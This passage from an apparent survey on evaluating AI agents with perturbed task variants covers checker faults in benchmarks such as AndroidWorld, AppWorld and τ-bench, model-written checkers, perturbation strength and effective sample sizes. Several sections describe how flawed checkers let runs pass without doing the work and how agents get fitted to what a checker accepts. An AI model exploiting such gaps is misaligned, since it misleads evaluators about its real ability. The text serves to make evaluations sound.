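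The code that changed the task can make the same change to the stored solution, such as replacing "recipient" with "payee" in the call. If the program disabled a route, the evaluator can try another approved one. In an environment too large to search, a strong agent can attempt the variant, with hints if necessary, and a person can confirm the result. If none of these methods finds a solution, the variant may still be solvable, so the evaluator should leave it out of the score and report the number of unresolved variants. *SkillShift-Bench* requires a working solution in each of its six test conditions and revises or discards tasks when a change removes the last one.

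### Faults that depend on the seed

The four tests have to run on the values the seed draws, because a template's checker can be right for most values and wrong for a few. Favreau, Lo and colleagues found several such cases in AndroidWorld while testing their own phone agent (*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, 2026).

One template asks for the total duration of this week's activities in a given category. With seed 72, the category was "skate boarding", but the app's other activities used "skateboarding". An agent that counted both spellings would get a different total from the checker's. The mismatch affected 1 of the 15 instances that the final evaluation drew for that app. The evaluated agent solved the task with the other two seeds and failed with seed 72.

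This agent succeeded in 98.0 percent of its 348 runs, so the ambiguous instance accounted for one of only seven failures. One faulty instance would matter little if the agent failed often. An evaluator who compared results across seeds without reading the task would have taken this failure as a sign that the agent was fragile.

In tasks from another template, the agent must delete recipes that use a certain ingredient. The checker searches each recipe's directions for the ingredient's name, but it converts only the directions to lowercase. For the 8 of 120 ingredients that have a capital letter, it finds no match and treats deleting nothing as the correct result. An agent that deletes the right recipes fails, and one that does nothing would presumably pass. None of the seeds in the study drew such an ingredient. If all ingredients are equally likely, three seeds have a 19 percent chance of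 drawing at least one. Running the untouched-state test on all 120 ingredients would find the error far more reliably than running a few seeds.

Two calendar templates can generate a task about the next event but schedule the expected event in the past. Favreau and colleagues found no affected instance in their runs, but a new seed could produce one.

Other faults occur in every instance of a template. One task asks the agent to copy certain expenses from a note, which the code marks with the word "Reimbursable". The checker only accepts the text without that marker, so an agent that copies what it sees always fails. None of the initial agent's 24 runs succeeded. The developers later added a general rule that such markers aren't part of the content, and the final agent solved the task with all three seeds. Developers can gradually fit an agent to what a checker accepts in this way, and new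 instances won't reveal it.

### Duplicate payments and extra fields

A checker can correctly verify the requested values and still miss other damage. Abrich audited 48 AppWorld and 39 WorkArena tasks by taking runs that completed a task correctly, changing one thing in each, and inspecting the stored data separately before running the benchmark's checker.

The checkers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing work or wrong values. The other 9 were harmless because the form field each run skipped already contained the right value.

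The checkers were worse at noticing unrequested changes. Repeating the last write produced a confirmed false pass in 6 of 48 AppWorld runs. Three came from the work-dinner template and three from a template that adds songs to a queue. Adding a rule about the expected number of new records fixed all six without failing any of the six correct runs.

In WorkArena, all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field passed when the checker ran once after submission. A script in the web page is meant to prevent this by setting a flag when someone changes an unrequested field, but submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag was lost before the checker ran. Checking after every entry caught some of the extra fields but missed all eight text or reference fields that were filled in last. Storing the flag outside the page solved the problem.

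Abrich read the checkers' code before choosing the edits, so these numbers show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often agents run into them. All his edits also started from the benchmark's own solution, so the audit hardly tested whether the checkers reject other correct solutions. Abrich cites a study suggesting that they do, in which Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 failures from five computer-use benchmarks, including WorkArena, and judged 15.3 percent of the fail verdicts to be wrong.

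Unnoticed duplicates are a particular risk in variants with timeouts, where an agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. AppWorld's published runs show that agents repeat calls even without injected faults. In 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, the agent sent the same request twice. All 29 runs failed, so none passed despite the duplicate. But if timeouts make duplicates more common and the checker doesn't count them, agents can pass the variants while making the error the variants were meant to reveal. A checker that works for the original task can therefore be inadequate for a variant with the same goal and database format.

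### A checker that overwrote the agent's work

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a more damaging fault involving τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The benchmark's scoring function compares the agent's final database with the one the reference solution would produce. To get the reference result, the function resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's data. The function's own verdict is correct, but Chen's test program scored the database again after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself.

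The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3 percent, but it fell to 65.5 percent when Chen replayed the agents' recorded calls on a clean database. The faulty setup had accepted 1,244 of the 1,491 runs that should have failed, or 83 percent. If it had wrongly accepted failed runs at that rate for both originals and variants, a true drop of 20 points in the success rate would have appeared as a drop of about 3.

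The error added between 24.0 and 33.6 points, depending on the agent, and the agent with the highest recorded score came third after the correction. Evaluators who make variants of an existing benchmark are likely to run its scoring function from their own code, as Chen did, so they should confirm that calling it twice returns the same result and leaves the data unchanged.

Chen also tested how well a set of eight such checks detects faults. He planted 21 defects from seven classes in each of three scoring setups. The defects included checkers that always pass, ignore the database, give verdicts that depend on the order of the runs, or demand exact spelling. Of the 63 resulting checkers, 57 behaved measurably differently from the correct one, and the checks detected 54 of those. The three they missed had the same defect, one in each setup, which made the checker hide its own internal errors.

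Only the tests with runs that did none of the required work exposed the checkers that always passed or ignored the database. Only the test with a correct solution that used an alternative spelling exposed the checkers that demanded one exact spelling. Chen designed both the defects and the checks, so the result of 54 out of 57 doesn't estimate the detection rate for unknown faults. The method also couldn't be applied to a second, separately built benchmark.

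### Checkers written by models

When a language model changes the goal of a task, a language model often has to write the new checker too. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write checkers for their 222 tasks, giving them each task's instruction and environment but not its existing checker or solution. They then tested the checkers on 4,993 cases, including alternative correct solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to cheat.

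The checkers from all 19 models rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Each model's checkers accepted between 21.1 and 70.2 percent of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2 and 96.3 percent of invalid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2 percent of valid solutions in tasks where they checked tool calls, but only 27.7 percent in tasks where they checked interactions or the resulting data. Most of the office and customer service tasks that variants start from are in this second group.

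GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, accepting 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6 percent of invalid ones. Suppose an evaluator used checkers with these error rates for the variants and kept the original checkers for the originals. An agent that truly succeeded 60 percent of the time on both would score about 43 percent on the variants (0.674 × 60 + 0.054 × 40), a false drop of 17 points. This is only a rough estimate, because real runs won't match the mix of test cases, but the drop is as large as many that robustness studies report.

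Most of these false rejections come from checkers that reject everything, and running one reference solution would expose such a checker. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine models, these checkers caused 87.9 to 96.0 percent of the false rejections. In a separate set of GPT-6 Astra's checkers, about a third rejected every test case.

The models tested their own checkers, but these tests often missed the problem. One checker rejected any tool that wasn't on its list of permitted tools, and the list omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. Another identified office items by keyword and missed headphones, so its expected total was wrong. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers closely. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that fit its mistaken assumption. In the other eight, it submitted the checker although no correct solution had passed in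 testing.

Human-written checkers also have faults. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of defects in their checkers or answer keys. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, a program counted skipped tests as passed. Outside Terminal-Bench, they excluded 8 of 230 tasks, or 3.5 percent.

Better instructions somewhat improve the checkers that models write. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a list of the evidence available to the checker, a library of unstated rules from fields such as finance and airline service, and nine principles for writing checkers. A program then tests each checker, and the agent rewrites it once if it crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state. Three of the researchers also worked on *VerifierBench*.

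Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Using the same language model throughout, Veritas reached 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.73 and 0.69 for the best of seven ordinary coding agents. Tasks from these two benchmarks had been used to develop the system. On two benchmarks of command-line tasks that had not been used, it reached 0.47 and 0.55, compared with 0.39 and 0.47. Veritas did better on all four benchmarks, but the improvement was modest, and the finished checkers still erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. They are not yet reliable enough to measure a drop of a few points without further tests.

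### Comparing the three methods directly

None of these audits compares templates, programmatic changes and language-model rewriting on the same tasks. AndroidWorld's faults and the errors in *VerifierBench* come from different tasks, and the researchers looked for them in different ways, so their rates can't be used to rank the methods.

A fair comparison would start from one set of original tasks with reference solutions. It would need at least two parts, because no single kind of change suits all three methods. The first would compare templates with language models at changing amounts and recipients, and the second would compare fixed code with language models at renaming fields or reformatting data. For each variant, reviewers who don't know how it was made would write several correct and several wrong final states, including duplicates and the results of unusual routes. The checker's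 verdicts on these states would give s and a for each method. The reviewers would also record tasks that are impossible or already solved.

The study would need about 370 independent variants per method to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent. Instances of one template don't count as independent. When Abrich made the same edit to several tasks from one template, the checker gave them all the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups. The study would therefore need about 370 templates, more than three times as many as AndroidWorld has, with only one or two instances of each.

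A study comparing fixed code with language models should report checker error rates before and after the four tests, and the share of variants that the tests discard. Fixed code would probably make fewer errors before testing, because it can often leave a proven checker unchanged. The result after testing is much harder to predict, because running a reference solution once would remove most of the language models' false rejections. But when a model invents a new goal, there is no reference solution to run, and a solution written by the same model could share the checker's mistake.

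## Whether perturbation strength can be controlled

To interpret a drop in an agent's score, readers need to know how much the tasks changed. A loss of 10 points is worrying if the evaluator only renamed a field, but reassuring if half the tools stopped working. Evaluators also have to increase the size of the change in steps if they want to find the point at which an agent fails.

### Three meanings of strength

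Researchers use "strength" to mean the size of an edit, the amount of task-relevant information it alters, or how much it lowers an agent's success rate. These can differ widely. Adding 300 words about a dinner to the request "Send 50 dollars to Alice Moreno" is a large edit, but the agent still has all the information it needs. Deleting "Moreno" removes only one word, but if the contacts also include Alice S., the request no longer specifies whom to pay. The effect on success also depends on the agent. The dark theme in OpenApps made UI-TARS fail almost every task but did not lower GPT-4o's success rate.

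*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case from robotics, in tests of models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. One instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. Replacing all of it with strings such as "xxx" removed all of its information, yet the robot made nearly the same movements as before. It was apparently repeating what it had learned in training and hardly using the instruction.

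If an evaluator defines strength by lost success, stronger changes hurt more by definition, so observing that they do is not evidence about agents. This circularity is harder to notice when the evaluator tries many edits and then sorts them into mild, medium and severe by the results. Suppose 30 edits are all equally harmful, and an agent has a 60 percent chance of success under each. With one run per edit on each of 25 tasks, the measured scores will vary by chance. The ten edits with the best scores will average about 70 percent and the ten with the worst about 50 percent, which looks like a convincing decline from mild to severe. If the agent runs again on the same edits, all three groups will average about 60 percent.

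### A distance limit from robotics

Zhou and colleagues define strength without reference to success. They describe a task as (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the scene and G is the success checker. The scene consists of the surroundings, the objects and the objects' starting positions. A changed task has to satisfy

distₖ(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ δₖ

Here x is one component of the task, such as the starting positions, and k is the kind of change. The changed component is x⁽ᵏ⁾, distₖ is a measure of distance suited to that kind of change, and δₖ is the largest distance allowed. Raising δₖ permits stronger changes, but the resulting set of variants can still contain many small ones. An evaluator who wants separate levels of strength also needs a lower limit for each level, for example moving an object by 0.3 to 0.4 units.

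A second condition is meant to exclude trivial changes:

d_TV(T, T⁽ᵏ⁾) > ε

T is the original task, T⁽ᵏ⁾ is the changed one and ε is the minimum distance between them. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But a task isn't a probability distribution, and the definition doesn't specify which distributions to compare. If they describe the possible starting scenes, the evaluator can check the condition in advance. If they describe the robot's movements, as the stated aim of causing "meaningful behavioral changes" suggests, the evaluator has to run the agent first. The condition would then exclude every change that the agent handles without changing its behavior, and perturbation strength would again depend on the outcome.

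A change to an object's starting position is easy to measure as a distance, and the models' success depended closely on that distance. OpenVLA and pi0 stopped succeeding once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. A stronger model, pi0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

### Distances for instructions, databases and tools

Software tasks have no equally obvious measure of distance. For an instruction, the simplest candidate is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, but this doesn't track how much the meaning changes. In a payment instruction, turning "fifty" into "fifteen" takes three edits and changes the amount, while a harmless rewording can take dozens. Shahriyar and colleagues showed that similarity between embeddings has the same weakness.

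A better measure starts with the facts that determine the correct outcome, which for a payment are the amount, currency and recipient. The evaluator records whether the new wording states, implies, contradicts or omits each fact. A goal-preserving rewording contradicts none of them, and its strength is the number of facts the agent has to infer. The evaluator measures length and counts typos separately. The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge what a sentence implies.

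Code can count the records added, changed and deleted in a database, but the total is a poor measure of perturbation strength. If the request mentions Alice, one new contact named Alice S. matters more than forty with other names. A more informative measure is the number of records that match a search term in the request, or the number that the reference solution has to read.

When a perturbation changes a tool interface, the evaluator can measure its strength as the share of calls in the reference solution that no longer work. Renaming "recipient" breaks one of the two calls that pay Alice, while renaming a field in a tool that the task doesn't need breaks none. A false tool description doesn't break any calls either, so the evaluator has to count false statements separately.

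These counts, such as the number of extra contacts and the number of renamed fields, cannot be converted into one another, so combining them into a single strength score requires someone to choose weights. Nested levels avoid this problem because a medium version that contains every edit in the light version and adds another is the larger change whatever the weights. The medium version may still be easier for an agent, because an added edit can restore information that an earlier one removed.

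### Rates and counts set in code

Fixed code can apply a perturbation rate exactly, but the agent may encounter a different one. Rabanser and colleagues set the probability of a fault at 20 percent per call. In their pseudocode, the wrapper retries a failed call up to three times before it reports anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so the chance that the agent sees a fault is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1 percent per call.

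With the hidden retries, an agent that makes ten calls in a run has a 19 percent chance of encountering at least one fault, compared with 89 percent without them. If the experiments used the code as printed, the retries would largely explain why most models kept nearly their full scores under faults.

When a language model makes the edits, code can still count them. In *WorkflowPerturb*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) started with 4,973 approved workflows, each a set of ordered steps, and had GPT-4o delete, merge or reword 10, 30 or 50 percent of the steps. A program rejected every result with the wrong number of changes. They were testing metrics that compare a generated workflow with an approved one, so they ran no agents.

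GPT-4o's first attempts failed these checks in 17.7 percent of the deletions, 27.5 percent of the mergers and 44.7 percent of the rewordings. After retries with other models, at most 1.3 percent still failed. A language model can therefore make a required number of edits if code checks the count, but without that check it will often make the wrong number.

The percentages are still coarse, because half of the workflows have at most six steps and removing one step out of six removes 17 percent. Every step also counts equally, although deleting "verify the account" may do far more damage than deleting "thank the customer". Kanda and colleagues therefore define severity as the share of edited steps and make no claim about the risk of running the edited workflow.

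They also specified in advance that a good metric should give 0.7 when 30 percent of the steps are deleted and should not change when steps are reworded. BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, instead fell from 0.81 to 0.68 and then rose to 0.72 as deletions increased. This happened because the metric compares only as many steps as the shorter workflow has. After many deletions, it compares only the first few, which have moved least from their original places. When an agent's score rises at a higher level of perturbation, the evaluator should likewise look for a fault in the checker before crediting the agent.

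### Levels described in a prompt

Rabanser and colleagues use prompts to define four levels of rewording. At the mild level, GPT-4o substitutes synonyms and changes the formality, and at the medium level it reorders the information. At the strong level, it rewrites the request as casual conversation and leaves some information implicit. At the fourth level, called naturalistic, it imitates real typing, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. The temperature rises from 0.7 at the mild level to 0.9 at the last two.

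These prompts specify the intended strength of the change, but nothing measures whether the generated text matches it. The only automatic check removes variations shorter than 10 characters. A higher temperature makes the wording more varied but doesn't guarantee a greater distance from the original. Typos and implicit information are different kinds of change, so the naturalistic level isn't a step above the strong one.

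A perturbation can make a task easier, as one of the published examples shows. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic version mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

In customer service tasks, the simulated user keeps the assigned style for the whole conversation. The agent therefore receives more reworded text in a long conversation than in a short one at the same level.

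The environment changes in the same study are easier to control, because fixed rules define them and each level includes the previous one. The mild level changes only naming conventions, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber". The medium level also changes formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and wraps each response in an extra layer. The severe level adds abbreviations, irrelevant context and noise in the tool output. It also turns "basic_economy" into "Y", which an agent may not be able to decode, so this level could remove information as well as reformat it.

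Rabanser and colleagues tested only naturalistic rewording and medium environment changes, so their experiments can't show whether losses grow with the perturbation level. They ran 15 models five times per task on the 165 tasks of GAIA's validation set and 26 tasks from τ-bench. The environment changes barely affected most models, but the effect of rewording varied widely. Most leading models lost very little on τ-bench, while several models had pronounced losses on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because few sequences of tool calls are valid, whereas on GAIA it can send the agent into an entirely different web search.

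They find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but struggle with rephrased instructions. However, the comparison depends on how much of each perturbation was applied. The rewording test changed every instruction, while the agents may have seen faults in only 2 percent of their calls. At a higher visible fault rate, technical failures could do more harm than rewording.

### Stacked changes in ToolRobustBench

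In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on short tasks that need a single tool call. They used 14 kinds of change and ran tests at all three of their levels (light, medium and heavy). Fixed rules produce each version. A light change to a tool's name might replace "get_weather" with another readable name, while a stronger change uses a name that looks like an internal code. Heavy versions often add further edits to the medium version.

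Every edit has a strength score, and a version's score is the sum of its edits' scores. For tool interfaces, the program also measures features such as how much of the original description remains. Before any model runs, it checks that light versions score lower than medium ones and medium lower than heavy, and it stops with an error if they don't. This check catches faulty versions, but it can't establish that the scores measure lost information correctly, because it only compares them with one another.

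Average success fell from 97.9 percent on unchanged tasks to 86.9, 72.4 and 49.1 percent at the three levels. The table gives the averages over the seven models for each group of changes.

| What changes | Unchanged | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| User's request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Tool output | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
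| Execution and error messages | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

The levels work well within a group. Scores fell from light to medium and again from medium to heavy in 27 of the 28 combinations of a model and a group. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score on execution problems rose from 43.1 to 55.6 percent. Some individual kinds of change also break the pattern. Zheng and colleagues explain that a blatant failure can be easier to recognize than an ambiguous mixture of old and new data.

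The "light" and "heavy" labels are a poor guide to harm across groups, since light changes to tool output did more harm than heavy changes to tool names. A larger edit can also improve performance. When the researchers put explicit aliases next to the altered tool names, GPT-5.4 mini's successes rose from 21 to 30 out of 30 tasks.

Part of the decline also comes from tasks that may have become impossible. In the hardest kind of change, the tool output loses some of the evidence for the answer. A human annotator could recover the answer at least partly from the altered output in 20 of 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. None of the seven models solved more than one of the 48 heavy tasks. The annotator could recover nothing in the other 13 heavy cases, which makes it hard to accept, for the heavy level, Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the failures don't result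 from systematically unrecoverable tasks.

The overall decline would remain without this kind of change, since leaving it out would raise the average at the heavy level only from 49 to about 53 percent. But it is the only one of the 14 kinds for which the paper reports recoverability at each level.

### Users who change their minds

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varies how much outdated information a conversation contains. It turns a task with a known answer into a dialogue in which the user revises the request. In the payment example, the user might first ask for a payment of 30 dollars and later correct it to 50, or ask the agent to add a note and then withdraw that request. The final request is the same as the original task, so the original checker still applies.

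Their dose is task-relevant information. They keep a withdrawn wish only if obeying it would change the checker's verdict, so harmless remarks don't count toward the dose. The three levels allow up to one, three and five replaced values per goal, and the same numbers of withdrawn wishes. Many tasks offer fewer opportunities, and the averages at the highest level were only 2.24 replaced values and 2.50 withdrawn wishes. It is therefore better to plot the scores against the actual numbers than against the limits.

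On 627 tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.419 to 0.384. The change varied by task type. The score on one set of programming problems fell from 0.582 to 0.273, while the score on function-calling tasks rose from 0.657 to 0.705, a gain of five tasks out of 105. Summarization scores stayed near 0.16, which was too low to fall much further.

Zhang and colleagues also tested eight models on 125 tasks. On average, the models fully solved 60.2 percent when they received the final request directly, and 36.3, 29.5 and 21.6 percent at the three levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model whose score did not fall at every step. It rose from 36.8 to 37.6 percent before falling to 20.0, but the rise amounts to one task, so it isn't evidence against a steady decline.

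The cause of the trend is less clear, because the average dialogue also grew from 13.2 turns at the lowest level to 37.1 at the highest. To test the effect of length, the researchers gave one model the complete request at the start and then added turns in which the user confirmed that nothing had changed. The model scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for a dialogue of the same length with revisions. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the drop from 0.778 to 0.469.

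On the 21 math problems, however, the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 over several turns, whether or not those turns included revisions. The extra turns could therefore account for the whole loss on these problems. The researchers also report only one such comparison. Separating the effect of length from that of outdated information along the whole trend would require a control at each of the three levels.

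These declines and those in *ToolRobustBench* come from increasing one kind of change. Xu and colleagues compared different kinds and found, though on few tasks, that rewording a tool description hurt performance more than removing a tool. The results are compatible because more of the same change usually hurts more, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to which of two different changes will hurt more.

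### Calibrating the levels

An evaluator should first choose a separate measure for each kind of change and decide which values count as light, medium and heavy. Templates and fixed code can set many of these values directly. When a language model does the rewriting, the evaluator has to measure the finished text and discard versions outside the intended range. In either case, the evaluator should record the strength of the change the agent actually encountered, such as the number of faults it saw, because this may differ from the intended strength.

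The next task is to confirm that the variants are solvable at every level. Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of all solvable tasks and a perturbation has no effect on it. If all the light variants are solvable, but 30 percent of the medium ones and 65 percent of the heavy ones are impossible, the agent will score 80, 56 and 28 percent. The result would look like a strong dose effect. These shares of impossible variants match the human audit of missing evidence in *ToolRobustBench*.

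Each task should appear in its original form and at every perturbation level. If the heavily perturbed version of a task is impossible, the evaluator should exclude that task from the comparison at all levels. Otherwise the levels contain different tasks, and their scores may differ for that reason alone. Where a stronger perturbation also adds turns or text, each level needs a control of the same length without the perturbation.

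To test for a trend, the evaluator calculates the differences between neighboring levels for each task and averages them over tasks. Comparing only the unchanged tasks with the heavy ones can mislead, because a score that falls at the light level and then stays flat would pass as a trend. Small steps take many runs to detect. If every task has a similar chance of success, distinguishing 60 from 55 percent takes roughly 1,500 runs at each level for the usual 80 percent chance of finding the difference. With 125 tasks and one run each, the difference between two levels can have a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The individual steps are therefore uncertain for most single models in the study of changing requests, but the fact that nearly all of them go in the same direction is good evidence of a trend.

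The final test needs tasks that weren't used to choose the levels. With separate test tasks, an evaluator can also legitimately use lost success to measure strength. The evaluator can estimate how much each edit lowers success on one set of tasks, use the estimates as weights in a combined strength score, and then keep the weights unchanged. If the score predicts the losses on new tasks, the claim that stronger changes hurt more is no longer circular, because the prediction could have failed. The new tasks should also be given to agents that weren't used to set the weights. A scale fitted to UI-TARS would rank a dark theme among the most severe changes, which would be wrong for GPT-4o.

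## How much new information additional variants give

Code can produce thousands of variants of a task once an evaluator has decided how strong the changes should be. But an agent that can send Alice 50 dollars can almost certainly send her 51, so testing a thousand amounts may tell the evaluator little more than testing one. An evaluator who counts them as a thousand independent tasks will report a score that looks far more precise than it is.

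### Wording, state and actions

Variants can differ in their wording, in the state of the environment, or in the actions a solution needs. "Could you get fifty bucks over to Alice for me?" differs from the original payment only in wording. Adding 40 contacts changes the state. "Pay Alice back what she last sent me" changes the actions, because the agent first has to look up a past transfer. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) makes similar distinctions and adds variety in the tools.

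All thousand payments to Alice need the same two calls, but a few of the amounts may still add information. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes repeated runs of an agent that call the same tools in the same order but fill in different values, so an agent can follow the right plan and still get an amount wrong. An amount with cents, or one equal to the whole balance, might expose such a mistake. Perhaps ten well-chosen amounts would be enough to check for this.

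How diverse a set of tasks looks depends on what the evaluator compares. *AgentMercury* (2026) plots a large set of generated business tasks by the words in their descriptions and by their tools. Only the plot by tools separates them clearly into groups such as billing and project management. This separation is limited evidence of diversity, because the plot appears to use the tools that each task makes available, and billing tasks naturally come with billing tools. Two tasks can have the same 14 tools available but require completely different ones, or have different tools available but solutions with the same structure.

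### The effective number of independent tasks

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) credits the standard correction to Kish, who published it in 1965, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to prompts that come from templates and groups of paraphrases. For n templates with m instances each, the effective number of independent tasks is

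N = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between results on instances of the same template, which is the share of the total variance in results that lies between templates. If r is 0, results on two instances of the same template are no more alike than results on instances of different templates. If r is 1, the agent passes either all instances of a template or none.

The formula follows from the variance of the average score. If a single result has variance v, then rv of that variance is between templates and (1 − r)v is within them. Averaging over n templates divides the first part by n, and averaging over all nm instances divides the second part by nm, so the average has variance rv/n + (1 − r)v/(nm). The average over N independent tasks has variance v/N, and N is the value that makes the two variances equal.

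The table shows what a thousand instances are worth.

| Correlation r | 100 templates, 10 instances each | 20 templates, 50 instances each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 526 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 22 |

For an agent that succeeds half the time, a thousand independent tasks would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the thousand tasks are instead variants split evenly among 100 templates, and outcomes on variants of the same template have a correlation of r = 0.5, the standard error is 3.7 points. With 20 templates, it is 8.0 points.

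Adding instances cannot make up for having too few templates, because N never exceeds n/r. At r = 0.5, a template is worth 1 independent task with one instance, 1.33 with two, 1.82 with ten, and just under 2 with a million. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for a language model that judges one item repeatedly. On one dataset, ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

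In a robustness test, the evaluator needs the correlation between the drops in score, which can differ from the correlation between the scores themselves. If a dark theme hides the "Pay" button, every payment that worked before will fail, so the drops are perfectly correlated and additional pairs give no new information. A typo that occasionally misleads the agent could produce nearly independent drops, even if the scores depend heavily on the template.

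*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between two models, where r should describe the differences between their results. On a set of exam questions from 14 subjects, r was typically only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even that cut the effective number of questions almost in half. For one pair of models, the effective number fell to about a thirtieth of the actual number.

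The formula is approximate, and evaluators can also calculate the standard error without estimating r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this by adding up how far the results in each cluster deviate together from the overall average. With small samples, a standard formula can still give the wrong interval. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave correct intervals at all sample sizes.

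### How similar instances are in practice

The value of r varies widely between benchmarks. *WorkBench* (2024) has 690 office tasks, ten from each of 69 templates. In 15 templates, an agent built on GPT-4 passed either all ten tasks or none. In most of the others, its success rate was between 10 and 90 percent. *WorkBench* takes this as a sign that the tasks within a template are diverse enough.

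In the same data, GPT-4's results within templates are also considerably correlated. It succeeded on 43 percent of all tasks. If its results within templates had been independent, the expected number of templates in which it passed every task or failed every task would be below one, but there were 15. If the templates' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for such data, r is about 0.35, and the 690 tasks give roughly as much information as 166 independent ones.

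Some of this variety comes from the state. *WorkBench* includes requests that depend on a condition, such as scheduling a meeting only if the calendar meets some requirement. When the condition isn't met, the correct solution changes nothing, so instances that look alike can need different actions. GPT-4 succeeded on 75 percent of the tasks that needed no action and 36 percent of the rest.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* has newer results for tasks on ServiceNow. A web agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 69.4 percent of instances, but it passed all ten instances for only 15.2 percent of task types. If instances of the same type always succeeded or failed together, both figures would be 69.4 percent. If every instance had the same independent chance of success, the agent would pass all ten for about 2.6 percent of types. New records and values made some difference, although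 chance differences between runs would also produce failures among the ten.

The split is similar in *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration tasks. Templates and the subcategories they belong to together explained a median of 37.5 percent of the variance in scores, and instances of the same template could have noticeably different scores. When all instances of a template had the same score, that score was often 0 or 1, so the template may have been too hard or too easy to show variation.

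Correlations can be much higher for plain questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests knowledge of industrial maintenance with about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, r ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, so thousands of questions gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. At a score of 75 percent, the correct margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if the questions are treated as independent. This margin is too wide to rank the three leading models.

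Agents probably have lower correlations partly because a long run has more points at which chance can affect the result. A low r can therefore come from an erratic agent as well as from varied instances. An evaluator can separate these causes by running some instances several times and estimating the variance between runs.

### Which differences an interval has to include

In the DigiWorld paper, D'Oro and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations to test what happens when an analysis ignores these levels. Each evaluation had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 runs per configuration. The spread at each level came from DigiWorld's real results.

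The 95 percent interval for each simulated evaluation came from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the collected results and recalculates the score. A correct method should produce intervals that contain the true score about 95 percent of the time.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
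| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Because all three methods used the same data, the simulation shows which differences an interval has to account for, but not how much collecting more configurations or scenarios would help. An interval made by redrawing only the runs also applies only to the 120 scenarios in the data.

Scenarios matter so much because the simulation was set up so that success rates varied far more between scenarios in one app (a standard deviation of about 0.25) than between configurations of one scenario (0.05). With 120 scenarios, the differences between scenarios alone give the overall score a standard error of about 2.3 points. Adding more themes, data profiles or runs can't reduce this error.

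The rise from 17 to 56 percent is harder to interpret. If configuration effects are independent, they add only about 0.1 points to the standard error, far too little to explain the rise. More likely, the interval widens because redrawing the configurations also redraws the chance differences between their runs, so the method counts that noise more than once. The final rise to 95 percent comes from including the scenarios, which are a large and real source of uncertainty.

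The 17 percent also depends on how much scenarios differ. In a second simulation with a scenario spread of 0.08, redrawing only the runs gave 60 percent coverage. The full method gave 100 percent, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

### Starting from the tool calls

If new templates are worth more than new instances, the evaluator needs a source of tasks with different solutions. Task writers usually think of a scenario first and then work out which tool calls it needs, so they tend to reuse the same few sequences. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) present TASTE, a method that chooses the sequence of tools first and then has a language model invent a task around it. They used it to build τᶜ-Bench, which has the same airline, retail and telecom settings as τ²-bench and the same number of tasks, 278.

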